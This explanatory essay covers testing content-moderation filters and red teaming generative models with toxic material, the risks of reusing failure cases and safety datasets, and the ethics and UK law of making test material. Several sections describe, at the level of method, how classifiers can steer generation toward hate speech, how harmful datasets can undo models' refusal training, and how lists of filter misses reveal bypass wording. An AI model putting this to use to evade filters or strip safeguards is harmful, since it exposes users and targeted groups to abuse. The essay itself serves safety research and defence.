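# Testing moderation filters with toxic material: protecting the testers and keeping failure cases from being misused

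## What a filter test is and what material it produces

A moderation filter is software that scores text, images or video for prohibited content and blocks or flags whatever scores above a threshold. Newspapers and social media companies use such filters, and one screens both the messages people send to ChatGPT and its replies. To find out whether a filter works, testers have to run prohibited material through it and record what gets past.

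The people who repair the filter need that list, but it is also a collection of abuse, hatred or pornography that a working filter is known to let through. Other people could reuse it, and somebody had to read the material to compile it. How far testers can avoid these harms and still get the list depends a good deal on the kind of test they run.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial filters with about five million queries. All five work in roughly the same way. A website sends a comment to the service, which returns a confidence score for each kind of hateful or abusive speech it covers. The website's operator chooses the threshold and what happens to comments that score above it, which may be deletion, an age barrier, a temporary hold or review by a human moderator. Some operators send human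 moderators only the comments that score close to the threshold.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator sets the threshold at 0.8. A hateful post that scores 0.75 goes through. That is a false negative, or a miss. A harmless post that scores 0.85, perhaps because its author quoted an insult in order to object to it, gets blocked, and that is a false positive. Each error has its own rate, and the two rates have different denominators, as the glossary that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, published in May 2026 sets out:

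- miss rate (false negative rate) = harmful items missed ÷ all harmful items in the test
- false positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items in the test

People often quote "accuracy" instead, which the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) defines as correct decisions divided by all decisions. Accuracy counts both kinds of error the same way. A filter with 90% accuracy on 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts has made 200 mistakes, which could be 200 hateful posts left up or 200 harmless posts removed.

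A lower threshold gives fewer misses and more false positives, and a higher one does the reverse. Commercial services balance these errors very differently. On one dataset, Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's text moderation service missed only 1.8% of the hateful comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. On another, Perspective, a filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged just 1.2% of the harmless items but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Perspective's scores were better than that result suggests. A randomly chosen hateful item from that dataset scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so much of the problem was probably the choice of threshold.

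### How a test runs

The tester starts by choosing both harmful and harmless items, because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect result on harmful items alone. Ofcom addressed this problem in a December 2024 consultation on tools that detect terrorist content and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess in most countries. Its proposed test sets would include harmless items as a control group, with extra "near-neighbours", which share telling features with the prohibited kind without belonging to it. Legal pornography is a near-neighbour of CSAM, and some religious content is a near-neighbour of terrorist content.

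Testing with near-neighbours reveals when a filter flags material that isn't hateful, a failure that is otherwise easy to overlook. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's service 400 items about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half not, and it flagged 385, including at least 185 that were not hateful.

Annotators then read or view each item and label it as hateful or not. They disagree fairly often. For their overall results on two of the datasets, Hartmann and colleagues kept only the items that every annotator had labeled the same way. This makes the test cleaner but removes the borderline posts, where filters presumably do worst. The tester also needs items that the developer did not use to build the filter. Otherwise, a good result may only mean that the filter was built using the same posts.

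The tester then sends each item through the filter, saves the score, and compares the result with the label. The resulting record contains the item itself, which is the harmful part, and routine data such as the item number, score, threshold, label, and filter version.

### A thousand posts and eighty misses

Say a company tests its filter on 1,000 hateful posts and a set of harmless ones. The filter catches 920 of the hateful posts and misses 80, a miss rate of 8%. Those 80 posts are the failure cases, which the company keeps as a record.

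Eight per cent is a realistic figure. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon's service missed 8.1% on a dataset of long and mostly explicit comments. But it missed 51.9% on a dataset of implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without using slurs, so a thousand such posts would have left about 519 failure cases. In *Evaluation in Online Safety*, Ofcom tested two commonly used hate speech classifiers on HateXplain, a labelled set of social media comments. One popular tool misclassified 87% of the true hate speech, according to Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024). The five commercial services in the Hartmann audit missed between 4% and 21% on items from HateXplain.

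A miss rate therefore depends on the filter, the threshold and the test set, and it doesn't measure the share of hate speech that gets through on a real website. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that systematic biases in the usual test sets leave real-world performance unclear. To address this, they drew a random sample from all the tweets posted on a single day, 21 September 2022.

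Even a random sample has a margin of error, and shrinking it takes more harmful material. If the filter misses 80 of 1,000 hateful posts, the true miss rate is plausibly between about 6.3% and 9.7%. To halve that margin, the company would need 4,000 hateful posts, which would produce about 320 failure cases instead of 80.

### What developers do with the misses

A developer can use the 8% figure to judge how bad the problem is, but somebody has to read the 80 posts and sort them to find out why it happens. Perhaps 50 use a coded term that is new to the filter, 20 are sarcastic, and 10 fall where the company's own rules are vague. These numbers are invented, but the kinds of failure are common. Each cause needs a different repair, and the repairs require different parts of the record.

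To catch the coded term, the developer will probably retrain the filter, adding the missed posts and similar ones to its training data with the correct label. This requires the full text of the posts. Once the filter has been trained on them, they are no longer useful as test material, so the next round needs new posts.

Moving the threshold requires only scores and labels. If 30 of the 80 misses scored between 0.7 and 0.8, lowering the threshold to 0.7 catches them and reduces the miss rate to 5%, but it also flags harmless posts that scored in that range. On a site where one post in a hundred is hateful, 100,000 posts include 99,000 harmless ones. If the false positive rate rises from 2% to 4%, the filter flags 1,980 more harmless posts to catch 30 more hateful ones, which few operators would accept.

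The vague cases may need no change to the software. Instead, the company rewrites its policy so that annotators can agree on what counts, then has the items labelled again. A handful of examples is usually enough for this.

Experts told Ofcom that companies testing generative AI sometimes skip the repair stage because they are eager to launch. A company that does so has built up a stock of harmful material without making anyone safer, which leaves it with very little reason to keep a record.

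### Red teaming a generative model

People had written the 1,000 posts in the example and put them online before the test began, and the company copied them. If it deletes its copies, the amount of hate speech in the world will be the same as before the test.

Red teaming, by contrast, means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. The term comes from the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that, with generative AI, it increasingly means provoking a model into producing hateful, pornographic or otherwise unwanted output, so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards before users do the same. A successful test therefore creates new harmful content.

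Ofcom's 2024 paper divides the work into four stages. A firm assembles a team and sets objectives; the team writes attack prompts and enters them into the model; the team analyses which prompts led to harmful output; and the firm acts on the findings and perhaps publishes them. The paper illustrates this with a fictional firm that wants to add a chatbot to its social media service, which is popular with children. The firm is worried about content that promotes eating disorders. Its testers write prompts by hand, then use a language model to turn these into 10,000 variations. Text and image classifiers identify the harmful responses. The team finds that the chatbot is worse with images than with text, and that prompts which ask it to play a role work especially well. The firm adds filters to the model's inputs and outputs, and delays the launch until they are in place. Ofcom estimates the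 labour at 143 person-days.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that get the model to produce the specified harm. Ofcom gives no rate for its fictional chatbot, but if it were 8%, the exercise would have created 800 new pieces of eating disorder content and 800 prompts that work. A bypass is a prompt, template or procedure that someone else could use unchanged to get past a filter, and red teaming routinely produces them. A test on existing posts yields bypasses only indirectly, to the extent that someone can study or repost the 80 missed posts.

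The attack success rate is not a miss rate, because red teamers adjust as they go and do more of what works. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the percentage depend heavily on who was attacking and for how long. Ofcom notes that even two exercises inside the same organisation are hard to compare.

The two kinds of test overlap. ToxiGen, the implicit hate speech dataset on which Amazon's filter did so badly, is used to test filters, but much of it is new hate speech that its makers generated with AI. Ofcom counts trying small variations of a prompt to get around a safety filter as a form of red teaming. It is more useful to ask whether the harmful item existed before a tester needed it than what the test is called.

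### Who does the work

Company staff do much of the testing, but far from all of it. OpenAI brought in about 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attack prompts from 324 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Gillespie and colleagues report that more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the leading language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and that such work is drifting towards outside contractors, often overseas. Academics such as Hartmann and colleagues audit filters from outside the companies, as do charities and campaign groups such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which tested six popular chatbots.

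Regulation is adding to the demand for filter tests. In November 2026, Ofcom recommended in *Online Safety* (2026) that certain services use technology that can detect CSAM images nobody has identified before. Software that matches uploads against a list of known images cannot do that, so these services will need filters that judge new material, and those filters need testing. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom decided against making independent tests compulsory, citing legal, technical and cost concerns. For now, then, the filters' developers will do the testing and hold most of the test sets and failure cases.

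### Three meanings of "separate"

Whether testers can keep a test record separate from harmful generation involves three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Whether the record needs to contain harmful content depends on what the company in the example wants it for, and on whether the company could have run the test with less harmful material. It could delete the posts and keep a spreadsheet of 80 rows, each with an item number, a score, a label and a short category. This would be enough to report the 8% and choose a new threshold, but not to retrain the filter.

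Keeping the record from helping someone produce harmful content or evade the filter is largely a matter of controlling who can see it and what the company publishes. Removing the harmful text is not enough, because a sentence explaining which trick defeated the filter may contain no hateful words and still show someone how to bypass it. A post full of well-known slurs can be vile to read but teach an evader almost nothing.

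Making the record can harm the people who do it, because reading toxic material for a living can do psychological damage. In the example, annotators read all 1,000 posts to label them, and someone then rereads the 80 misses closely to work out what went wrong. Keeping the posts on a locked server doesn't protect these people, and neither does deleting the posts once the annotators have read them.

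## How failure cases can be reused to produce harmful content

The simplest way to misuse the 80 posts that got past the filter is to repost them. Someone with a language model can also use them to generate new harmful text, because software that recognises such text has a lot in common with software that writes it. Part of this risk comes from the filter itself and would exist even if nobody kept the failure cases.

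### From detecting to producing

A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts and picks among them. Call a text x, and the probability that the model writes it p(x). A filter takes a finished text and estimates p(harmful | x), the probability that the text is harmful given what it contains. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two:

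p(x | harmful) ∝ p(harmful | x) p(x)

The left-hand side is the probability of each text among the model's harmful outputs, and ∝ means "is proportional to". So anyone with a generator and a filter can, in principle, use them to produce harmful text.

The simplest way to produce toxic content with a filter is to let a generator run and keep only what the filter flags. Suppose 1% of the generator's outputs are toxic, and the filter catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 80 toxic ones and 198 harmless ones, so the toxic share rises from 1% to about 29% without the person writing anything. A second filter with the same error rates would raise it to 94% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, since filters tend to misjudge the same posts.

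Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and it is inefficient because the generator has to write 125 texts for every toxic one the filter picks out. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) reduces this inefficiency by using the classifier while the model is still writing. The classifier predicts from an unfinished sentence whether the finished one will have the desired property. The method then multiplies that prediction by the model's own probability for each possible next word.

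Yang and Klein tried this on harmless properties such as formality and rhyme. In one test, they gave the software the first line of a couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and it had to supply a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, never succeeded on its own, but with the classifiers it succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time on the automatic checker, which was rather narrow. A classifier can therefore make a model produce text that it would almost never write by itself.

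Using a moderation filter to produce harmful text still requires a language model. *Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data* describes models that estimate from a genetic sequence whether a virus can infect people, and the sequences with the highest possible scores were meaningless repeats. Text made only to maximize a moderation filter's score, without a language model, would presumably be gibberish too. This is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because anyone can now download a fluent model.

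Researchers have also deliberately generated text that filters misjudge, in order to improve the filters. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. For 14,174 of these, they used a hate speech classifier to steer GPT-3 towards text the classifier would get wrong, both toxic statements it would miss and harmless ones it would flag. Further training on the collection improved existing classifiers by 7 to 19% on three sets of human-written posts. In a sample of 792 statements, 90% could pass for human writing. Hartvigsen and colleagues made the data and code public, so the same files that help developers repair filters also give other people a large stock of hate speech that is hard for filters to detect.

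### The drug designers' experiment

The best-known case of using a detector to produce what it was built to detect comes from chemistry. In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for drugs for rare diseases, was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. The organisers wanted to hear how drug-design software might be misused. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try misusing such software themselves.

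Urbina and Ekins's software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule loses points for predicted toxicity. Urbina and Ekins made it gain points instead, and aimed the search at substances similar to the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules. These included VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than VX. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the 2022 commentary on the experiment, adds that the training data had not included these nerve agents. Urbina and Ekins didn't narrow down the list, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules.

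Critics replied that proposing a molecule is much easier than making one. Chris Bassil points out in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* that a designer still has to deal with stability, volatility, raw materials, manufacturing and regulators, which is also why AI hasn't produced many miracle drugs. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly failed to do what looked possible on paper. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has enough chemical weapons without new ones from AI.

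These are good objections as far as weapons go. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes a series of barriers between intention and attack, and designing the molecule is only an early one. The attacker then has to find the ingredients, synthesise and purify the compound, make enough of it and deploy it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025) attributes the absence of documented amateur nerve-agent production to controls on the ingredients. It also argues that AI is eroding this protection, and *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* takes a similar view. But the objections don't undermine the experiment's main finding. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed how easily a design tool can be redirected, not that these particular structures are poisonous.

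This objection mostly doesn't apply to hate speech, because a hateful paragraph is ready to post once the model has written it, with no ingredients to buy or purify. Its author still needs an audience, and on a moderated website the filter can block the post, so it helps the author to know what the filter misses. The stakes are far lower than with nerve agents, so the MegaSyn story is good evidence of how easily people can reverse a score, but not of how much damage would follow.

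### Steering with a toxic model

Toxic text has protective uses beyond repairing filters, and one of them can be closely related to producing toxic text. By 2020 it was clear that language models had picked up toxicity from the web pages used to train them. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported non-negligible amounts of toxic and abusive text in the training collections, and found that further training on cleaner text reduced the models' toxicity but did not eliminate it.

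Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, proposed to use a toxic model as a guide to what to avoid. They trained one copy of GPT-2 further on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic, and called it the anti-expert. Another copy, the expert, got about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. An ordinary model does the writing, and at each word the method adjusts its probabilities:

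new probability ∝ ordinary probability × (expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability)^α

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the ordinary model gives each of two words a 50% chance. The expert gives the first word 40% and the second 60%, and the anti-expert gives the reverse. With α at 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, the first word's chance falls from 50% to about 16%.

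Given 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations of each, plain GPT-2 wrote something toxic at least once for 52% of the prompts. DExperts cut this to about 13%. With only about 650 toxic comments and about three minutes of training on one graphics processor, it did roughly as well as the strongest earlier method.

The ratio of expert to anti-expert plays the same role in this formula as the filter's score in Bayes' rule, and it can steer text in either direction. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with models trained on positive and negative film reviews. When they started from neutral prompts, the output was positive 94% of the time with positive steering and 4% of the time with negative steering. Steering positive prompts towards negative text was easier than the reverse. They warn that people could use any controllable method of this kind to generate hateful text automatically.

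Five years later, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar repeated the experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), using a toxic model that the DExperts team had released. On standard prompts, every output scored as safe, whereas about 4.2% of unmodified GPT-2's outputs had scored as unsafe. On prompts from ToxiGen, which contain implicit hate, 98.5% of outputs scored as safe. Generating each text took two seconds instead of 0.2. Perspective scored the outputs, and it had missed three-quarters of the hateful items in one of Hartmann and colleagues' datasets, so the figure for implicit hate is probably too high.

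Newer methods mostly outperform DExperts. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports a 1.5% chance of a toxic continuation for its own method, against 12.8% for DExperts. The comparison is rough, because the same table puts plain GPT-2 at 25%, half of what Liu and colleagues measured. Some newer methods also need no separate toxic model. *DSCD* (2025) looks for the layers responsible for toxicity in the generating model itself, and *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) changes the numerical form of the input without changing the model. This weakens one argument for collecting toxic text, at least in English. Models steered by experts still need suitable text in every language they cover, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls good multilingual experts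 a bottleneck.

### Safety datasets as training data for harm

Collections of harmful questions and answers can be reused more directly. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes BeaverTails, one of the largest, as 333,963 question-and-answer pairs labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, covering 14 categories of harm. People working on safety use it to train classifiers and check how models behave.

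Researchers also use BeaverTails to attack models. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but further training on harmful answers can undo this, so anyone who designs a defence has to test it against such an attack. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) takes the harmful training examples for its attack, its test questions and the classifier that judges the answers from the BeaverTails project. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) also attacks models with BeaverTails. It names only two published methods that offer some resistance in models whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, are public.

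In these cases defenders were attacking their own systems, so the cases prove that the material works for this purpose but give little evidence of how often malicious people use it. The datasets may also help attackers less than they seem to. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that small collections of harmful examples can override a model's safety training, but that data with no explicitly harmful content can sometimes weaken it about as much. If so, locking up every harmful dataset would not prevent attacks on safety training.

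Whether failure cases suit this use depends on their form. The 80 missed posts are standalone pieces of text, but a red-teaming record, such as the one from Ofcom's fictional chatbot test, pairs each prompt with the harmful answer it produced, as BeaverTails does.

A red team could replace the harmful answer in each prompt-answer pair with a refusal and still use the pairs to retrain the chatbot. The Safety-Tuned Llama dataset, which *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* also uses, has 2,483 pairs, some of which join a potentially harmful prompt to a safe refusal. Training on these makes a model more likely to refuse. The red team would lose the examples it needs to retrain a filter on the chatbot's outputs, and the remaining prompts might still work as bypasses. Even so, the edited record would be much less useful to someone who wants a model that complies.

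### Toxic data that makes models easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that toxic training data can improve a model, which gives developers a reason to keep it. They trained a series of small language models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the toxic share from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

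As one would expect, the models that had read more 4chan wrote more toxic text, at least up to 20%. Li and colleagues then steered each model while it was writing, by shifting its internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 100, with prompts from ToxiGen, the results for the clean model and the one with 10% toxic data were:

| | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
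|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The proposed explanation is that a model trained on plenty of toxic text develops a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so a correction can target it with little effect on anything else. Consistent with this, weak steering reduced general language ability about equally in the two models. Strong steering reduced it considerably more in the toxic-data model, so the 2.6 came with a greater loss of that ability. The benefit shrank above 10%. Under strong steering, adversarial prompts also succeeded less often against the toxic-data model, 38.5% compared with 46%, but with 200 prompts a gap of that size could be due to chance.

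Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic training data, which seems too strong a claim given that they tested billion-parameter models and used Perspective to score toxicity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports their view but says that filtering out especially harmful examples may still be necessary. Other papers report good results from the opposite approach. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans the text before training and reports much less toxicity, with slightly worse writing quality. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) finds the most harmful words in the training data and suppresses their influence, which reduced toxicity by up to ten times.

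In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model resisted later attempts to teach it the subject far better than models with other safeguards did. But when they tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxicity, they found no consistent benefit of this kind. They suspect that filtering works for dangerous science because it is precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for toxicity because it is a propensity that a model can display without knowing anything in particular.

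Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide some support. They filtered medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power, yet it learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

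The 4chan experiment has limited relevance to a company with 80 failure cases. Ordinary posts from the forum made up 10% of the training data, or roughly two billion word fragments. Eighty posts would make no difference to a model trained on that much text, so the experiment gives developers a reason to keep toxic text in general, but not a list of one filter's mistakes.

### Whether the two uses can be separated

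One view is that protective data can't be separated from harmful data because they are the same data. BeaverTails is strong evidence for this, since people use the same file to attack and defend models. Campbell and colleagues also provide strong evidence. They left the most sensitive entries out of chemical datasets and found that models could extrapolate to the missing region from the rest. By analogy, a company that deletes its 80 failure cases but releases the other 920 hateful posts may have removed less than it thinks.

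The claim that the data are the same holds only for a complete record. Nobody can train a model to write hate speech from scores and labels alone, and replacing harmful answers with refusals changes what a red-teaming record can be used for. Campbell and colleagues themselves added random errors to only the sensitive entries in chemical data. Models trained on the result predicted badly for those entries, but the rest of the data stayed usable. It is unclear how well this would work for text, where a garbled post might be no use to anyone. Still, people can alter data to suit one purpose much better than another.

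Ordinary toxic text is already easy to find. Billions of words of 4chan posts are available, ToxiGen is a free download, and someone who needs 650 hateful comments can find them in an afternoon. A leak of a thousand plain, slur-filled posts would therefore give such a person very little uplift, meaning the effort, skill or money that a piece of information saves someone who wants to do harm. This reasoning does not extend to CSAM, because every copy is a harm and a crime in itself.

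A list of failure cases makes it easier to find toxic text that the filter accepts. In the worked example, the filter accepted 9,722 of the 10,000 outputs, and only 20 of those were toxic. Without the list, someone would have to read about 486 accepted texts, on average, to find each toxic one. The filter can't help with the search because it misclassifies these texts. The list supplies the two things needed to identify them, which are a human judgement that the text is harmful and a record that the filter accepted it.

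Against a filter with an 8% miss rate, a person who writes hateful posts on purpose will get roughly one in twelve through by luck, although each failed attempt may lose them the account. A list of the filter's misses also shows which wording gets through. Of the 80 misses in the example, 50 used the same coded term. One such post looks like any other abuse, but 50 together reveal the term, and the next post that uses it will probably get through too. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) warns of a similar risk with tools that rewrite toxic comments, since a dishonest user could work out a platform's rules from them and switch to neutral-sounding terms. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the abuse in the 80 posts is a propensity that nobody can take off the internet, while the fact that one term defeats one filter is precise knowledge. That knowledge is available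 in very few places, so withholding it can work.

How useful the list is to an adversary also depends on what they can find out without it. Someone who can buy access to a commercial filter can test their own posts on it, much as Hartmann and colleagues did in their audit. Failure cases are more useful when they come from a filter that a platform keeps private.

The evidence best fits the view that separability is a matter of degree. Volume matters most for training a model, and 80 posts are few for that, although the DExperts result suggests that several hundred can be enough. Specificity matters more than volume for evading a filter, so one sentence that names the coded term could help more than a million assorted insults.

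Once the company's retrained filter catches the coded term, the 50 posts are little more useful to an evader than ordinary abuse, at least on that company's site. Other companies' filters may still have the same gap. ToxiGen's hardest statements were generated to fool one classifier, and Hartvigsen and colleagues found that such statements fooled others as well.

Some weaknesses also stay open because fixing them would cause too many other problems. One example is the 30 misses that the company could catch only by lowering its threshold, which would also flag many more harmless posts. If it keeps the threshold where it is and finds no other fix, those posts will keep getting through, and they will need the tightest access restrictions for as long as the filter is in use.

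## Deciding whether test material may be made: ethics and law

A team that plans to make new harmful material for a test, like the one in Ofcom's fictional chatbot exercise, must first decide whether it should and whether it legally can. The answers often differ. In Britain and the United States, a person can generally write racist abuse and keep it on a private server without breaking the law, though doing so may still be a bad idea. Generating child abuse images to check a model's safeguards might prevent a good deal of harm, but the tester could go to prison for it.

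### The Menlo principles

Computer security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for years, because they write attack code and study stolen data. They usually refer to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It sets out four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. The first three come from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of US rules on medical and behavioural research.

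Respect for persons means letting people choose whether to take part and giving extra protection to those who can't choose, such as children. Beneficence means weighing likely benefits against likely harms and reducing the harms where possible. Justice concerns who carries the burdens and who gets the benefits. The fourth principle requires researchers to obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the results.

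The Menlo Report's most useful addition to the Belmont Report is its attention to people who never take part in the research. The person most at risk in a drug trial is usually the one who takes the drug, but in a filter test it may be a woman whose face appears in a generated image, or someone who receives one of the 80 missed posts after a leak.

### Necessity, benefit and consent

The team should first check whether a test needs new material, because unneeded material has no benefit to justify even a small harm. It should consider whether existing posts would be enough, or whether it could use proxy content, which is harmless material that stands in for the prohibited kind.

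A team can sometimes learn what a model is capable of without producing the worst output. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes a rule of thumb from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child protection technology, that a model that can draw a child and a nude adult can also draw sexual images of children. If that is right, a team can establish that a model has this capability without generating such an image. But the rule doesn't show whether the model's safeguards would stop it.

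Filtering the training data doesn't remove the need to test either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose makers had filtered out about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children. The model could still combine that concept with another and draw a child wearing glasses.

Necessity also limits how much material to make. If testers had written the 50 posts with the coded term themselves, the first few would have shown that the filter could miss the term, and the rest would only have made the estimated miss rate more precise. That precision can help when a company is choosing between two filters, but a team looking for weaknesses can stop once new items no longer reveal new kinds of failure.

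The next question is whether the expected benefit is proportionate to the harm. The benefit depends heavily on whether anyone will repair the filter. A team that expects the company to skip the repairs has a poor case for making the material. An outside auditor can't retrain a company's filter, but the auditor's findings may persuade the company to do so or deter customers from using the filter. The harms include distress to the people who do the work, the possibility of a leak, and the help that leaked records would give people trying to evade the filter.

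A team should also consider the people whom the material depicts or targets. An insult to an invented person in a made-up comment thread has no individual victim, whereas a sexual image with a real woman's face does. Hateful text about whole groups, like the toxic statements in ToxiGen, falls in between. Members of those groups benefit if filters improve, but they bear most of the risk if people reuse the statements, and nobody can ask a whole group for permission. Under the justice principle, a team should at least check that its filter gets better for those groups and doesn't just start flagging everything that mentions them.

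Consent can settle whether some test material may be made or used. An adult volunteer can agree to have their likeness used to test a "nudification" tool, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. An actor who agreed to appear in a pornographic film has not agreed to become test data. Authors of public posts almost never consent to their use, although copying a hateful post seems a small wrong to its author. Children cannot consent to sexual images. Testers and annotators can consent to viewing toxic material only if they know beforehand what they will see and can refuse without losing pay.

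### What ethics boards review

A university project would normally take such questions to an ethics board. US boards apply the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, which covers little of the danger in a filter test. It defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. An annotator who labels a post as hateful provides information about the post rather than about themselves. A board may therefore treat annotators as staff, even if they read abuse all day, and leave their employer to deal with the effects on them.

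Annotators become human subjects if researchers study them, for instance by comparing how men and women label the same posts. *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) describes a loophole that lets researchers avoid oversight by collecting the data in one study and analysing it in another.

Public posts generally don't count as private information under the Common Rule, so a team can often copy a thousand of them with little or no review. When boards weigh the risks of research under the rule, they are also supposed to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board that takes this literally will not consider whether someone could use the failure cases to evade the filter, which may be the biggest risk in the project. A company that takes no federal research money usually has no duty to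 consult a board.

Security conferences have filled part of this gap. Since 2025, USENIX Security, one of the field's main academic conferences, has required every paper to discuss its ethics. Under its guidelines, authors should consider everyone the work affects. The guidelines also cover the research team's wellbeing, including exposure to disturbing content. Reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds even if an ethics board approved the study. However, this check comes late, because the team has already made the material by the time reviewers see the paper.

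### Whether a good purpose changes the wrong

Most people who object to making new hateful or sexual material for tests accept that filters need testing. They complain that a tester who writes a racist tirade has produced hateful material, even if the purpose was to test a filter.

For hateful text, the purpose of writing it seems to matter a great deal. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that such speech does its damage in public, by undermining people's assurance that their society accepts them as equals. A tirade on an encrypted drive doesn't do that. The tester isn't asserting it either, any more than a lexicographer who defines a slur is insulting anyone. But this defence depends on keeping the files secure, because after a leak the text reads exactly the same and nobody can see why the tester wrote it.

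A fake nude of a real person is harder to excuse. It is wrong largely because it uses someone's body or face sexually without their permission, and that is still true when a tester makes it to check a filter. Testers also seldom need such images, because a volunteer's likeness or an invented face would usually work as well.

The hardest case is a realistic abuse image of a child who does not exist. Supporters of testing point to how much abuse material it might prevent. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that the charity's analysts identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The harm from a few images that a tester makes, records and destroys seems small in comparison.

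Opponents can reply that the child may not be wholly invented. Mithani reports that many of these images are made with open-source models trained partly on photographs of real abuse, so a tester who uses such a model still exploits the victims. Others think the images are wrong even without a victim. The philosopher Morgan Luck pointed out in 2009 that most people accept murder in video games but not child abuse, although neither harms a real person, and called this the gamer's dilemma. Philosophers still disagree about what explains the difference.

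Making such images is probably easiest to justify when no other test can show whether the safeguards work, and even then only for a few people working under supervision. The British government has taken roughly this approach.

### British law on test material

Hateful text causes few legal difficulties as long as it stays private. Under the Public Order Act 1986, holding racially inflammatory material is an offence only if the holder has it with a view to publishing or displaying it, and intends to stir up racial hatred or is likely to do so. Much sexual material, by contrast, is illegal simply to make or possess, and English courts treat even downloading an indecent image of a child as making one. There is a defence for people who needed to make such an image to prevent or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove it in court, so few companies would tell their staff to rely on it.

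In the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson acknowledged that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, creates new offences that could apply to testers, but also a power to protect some of them.

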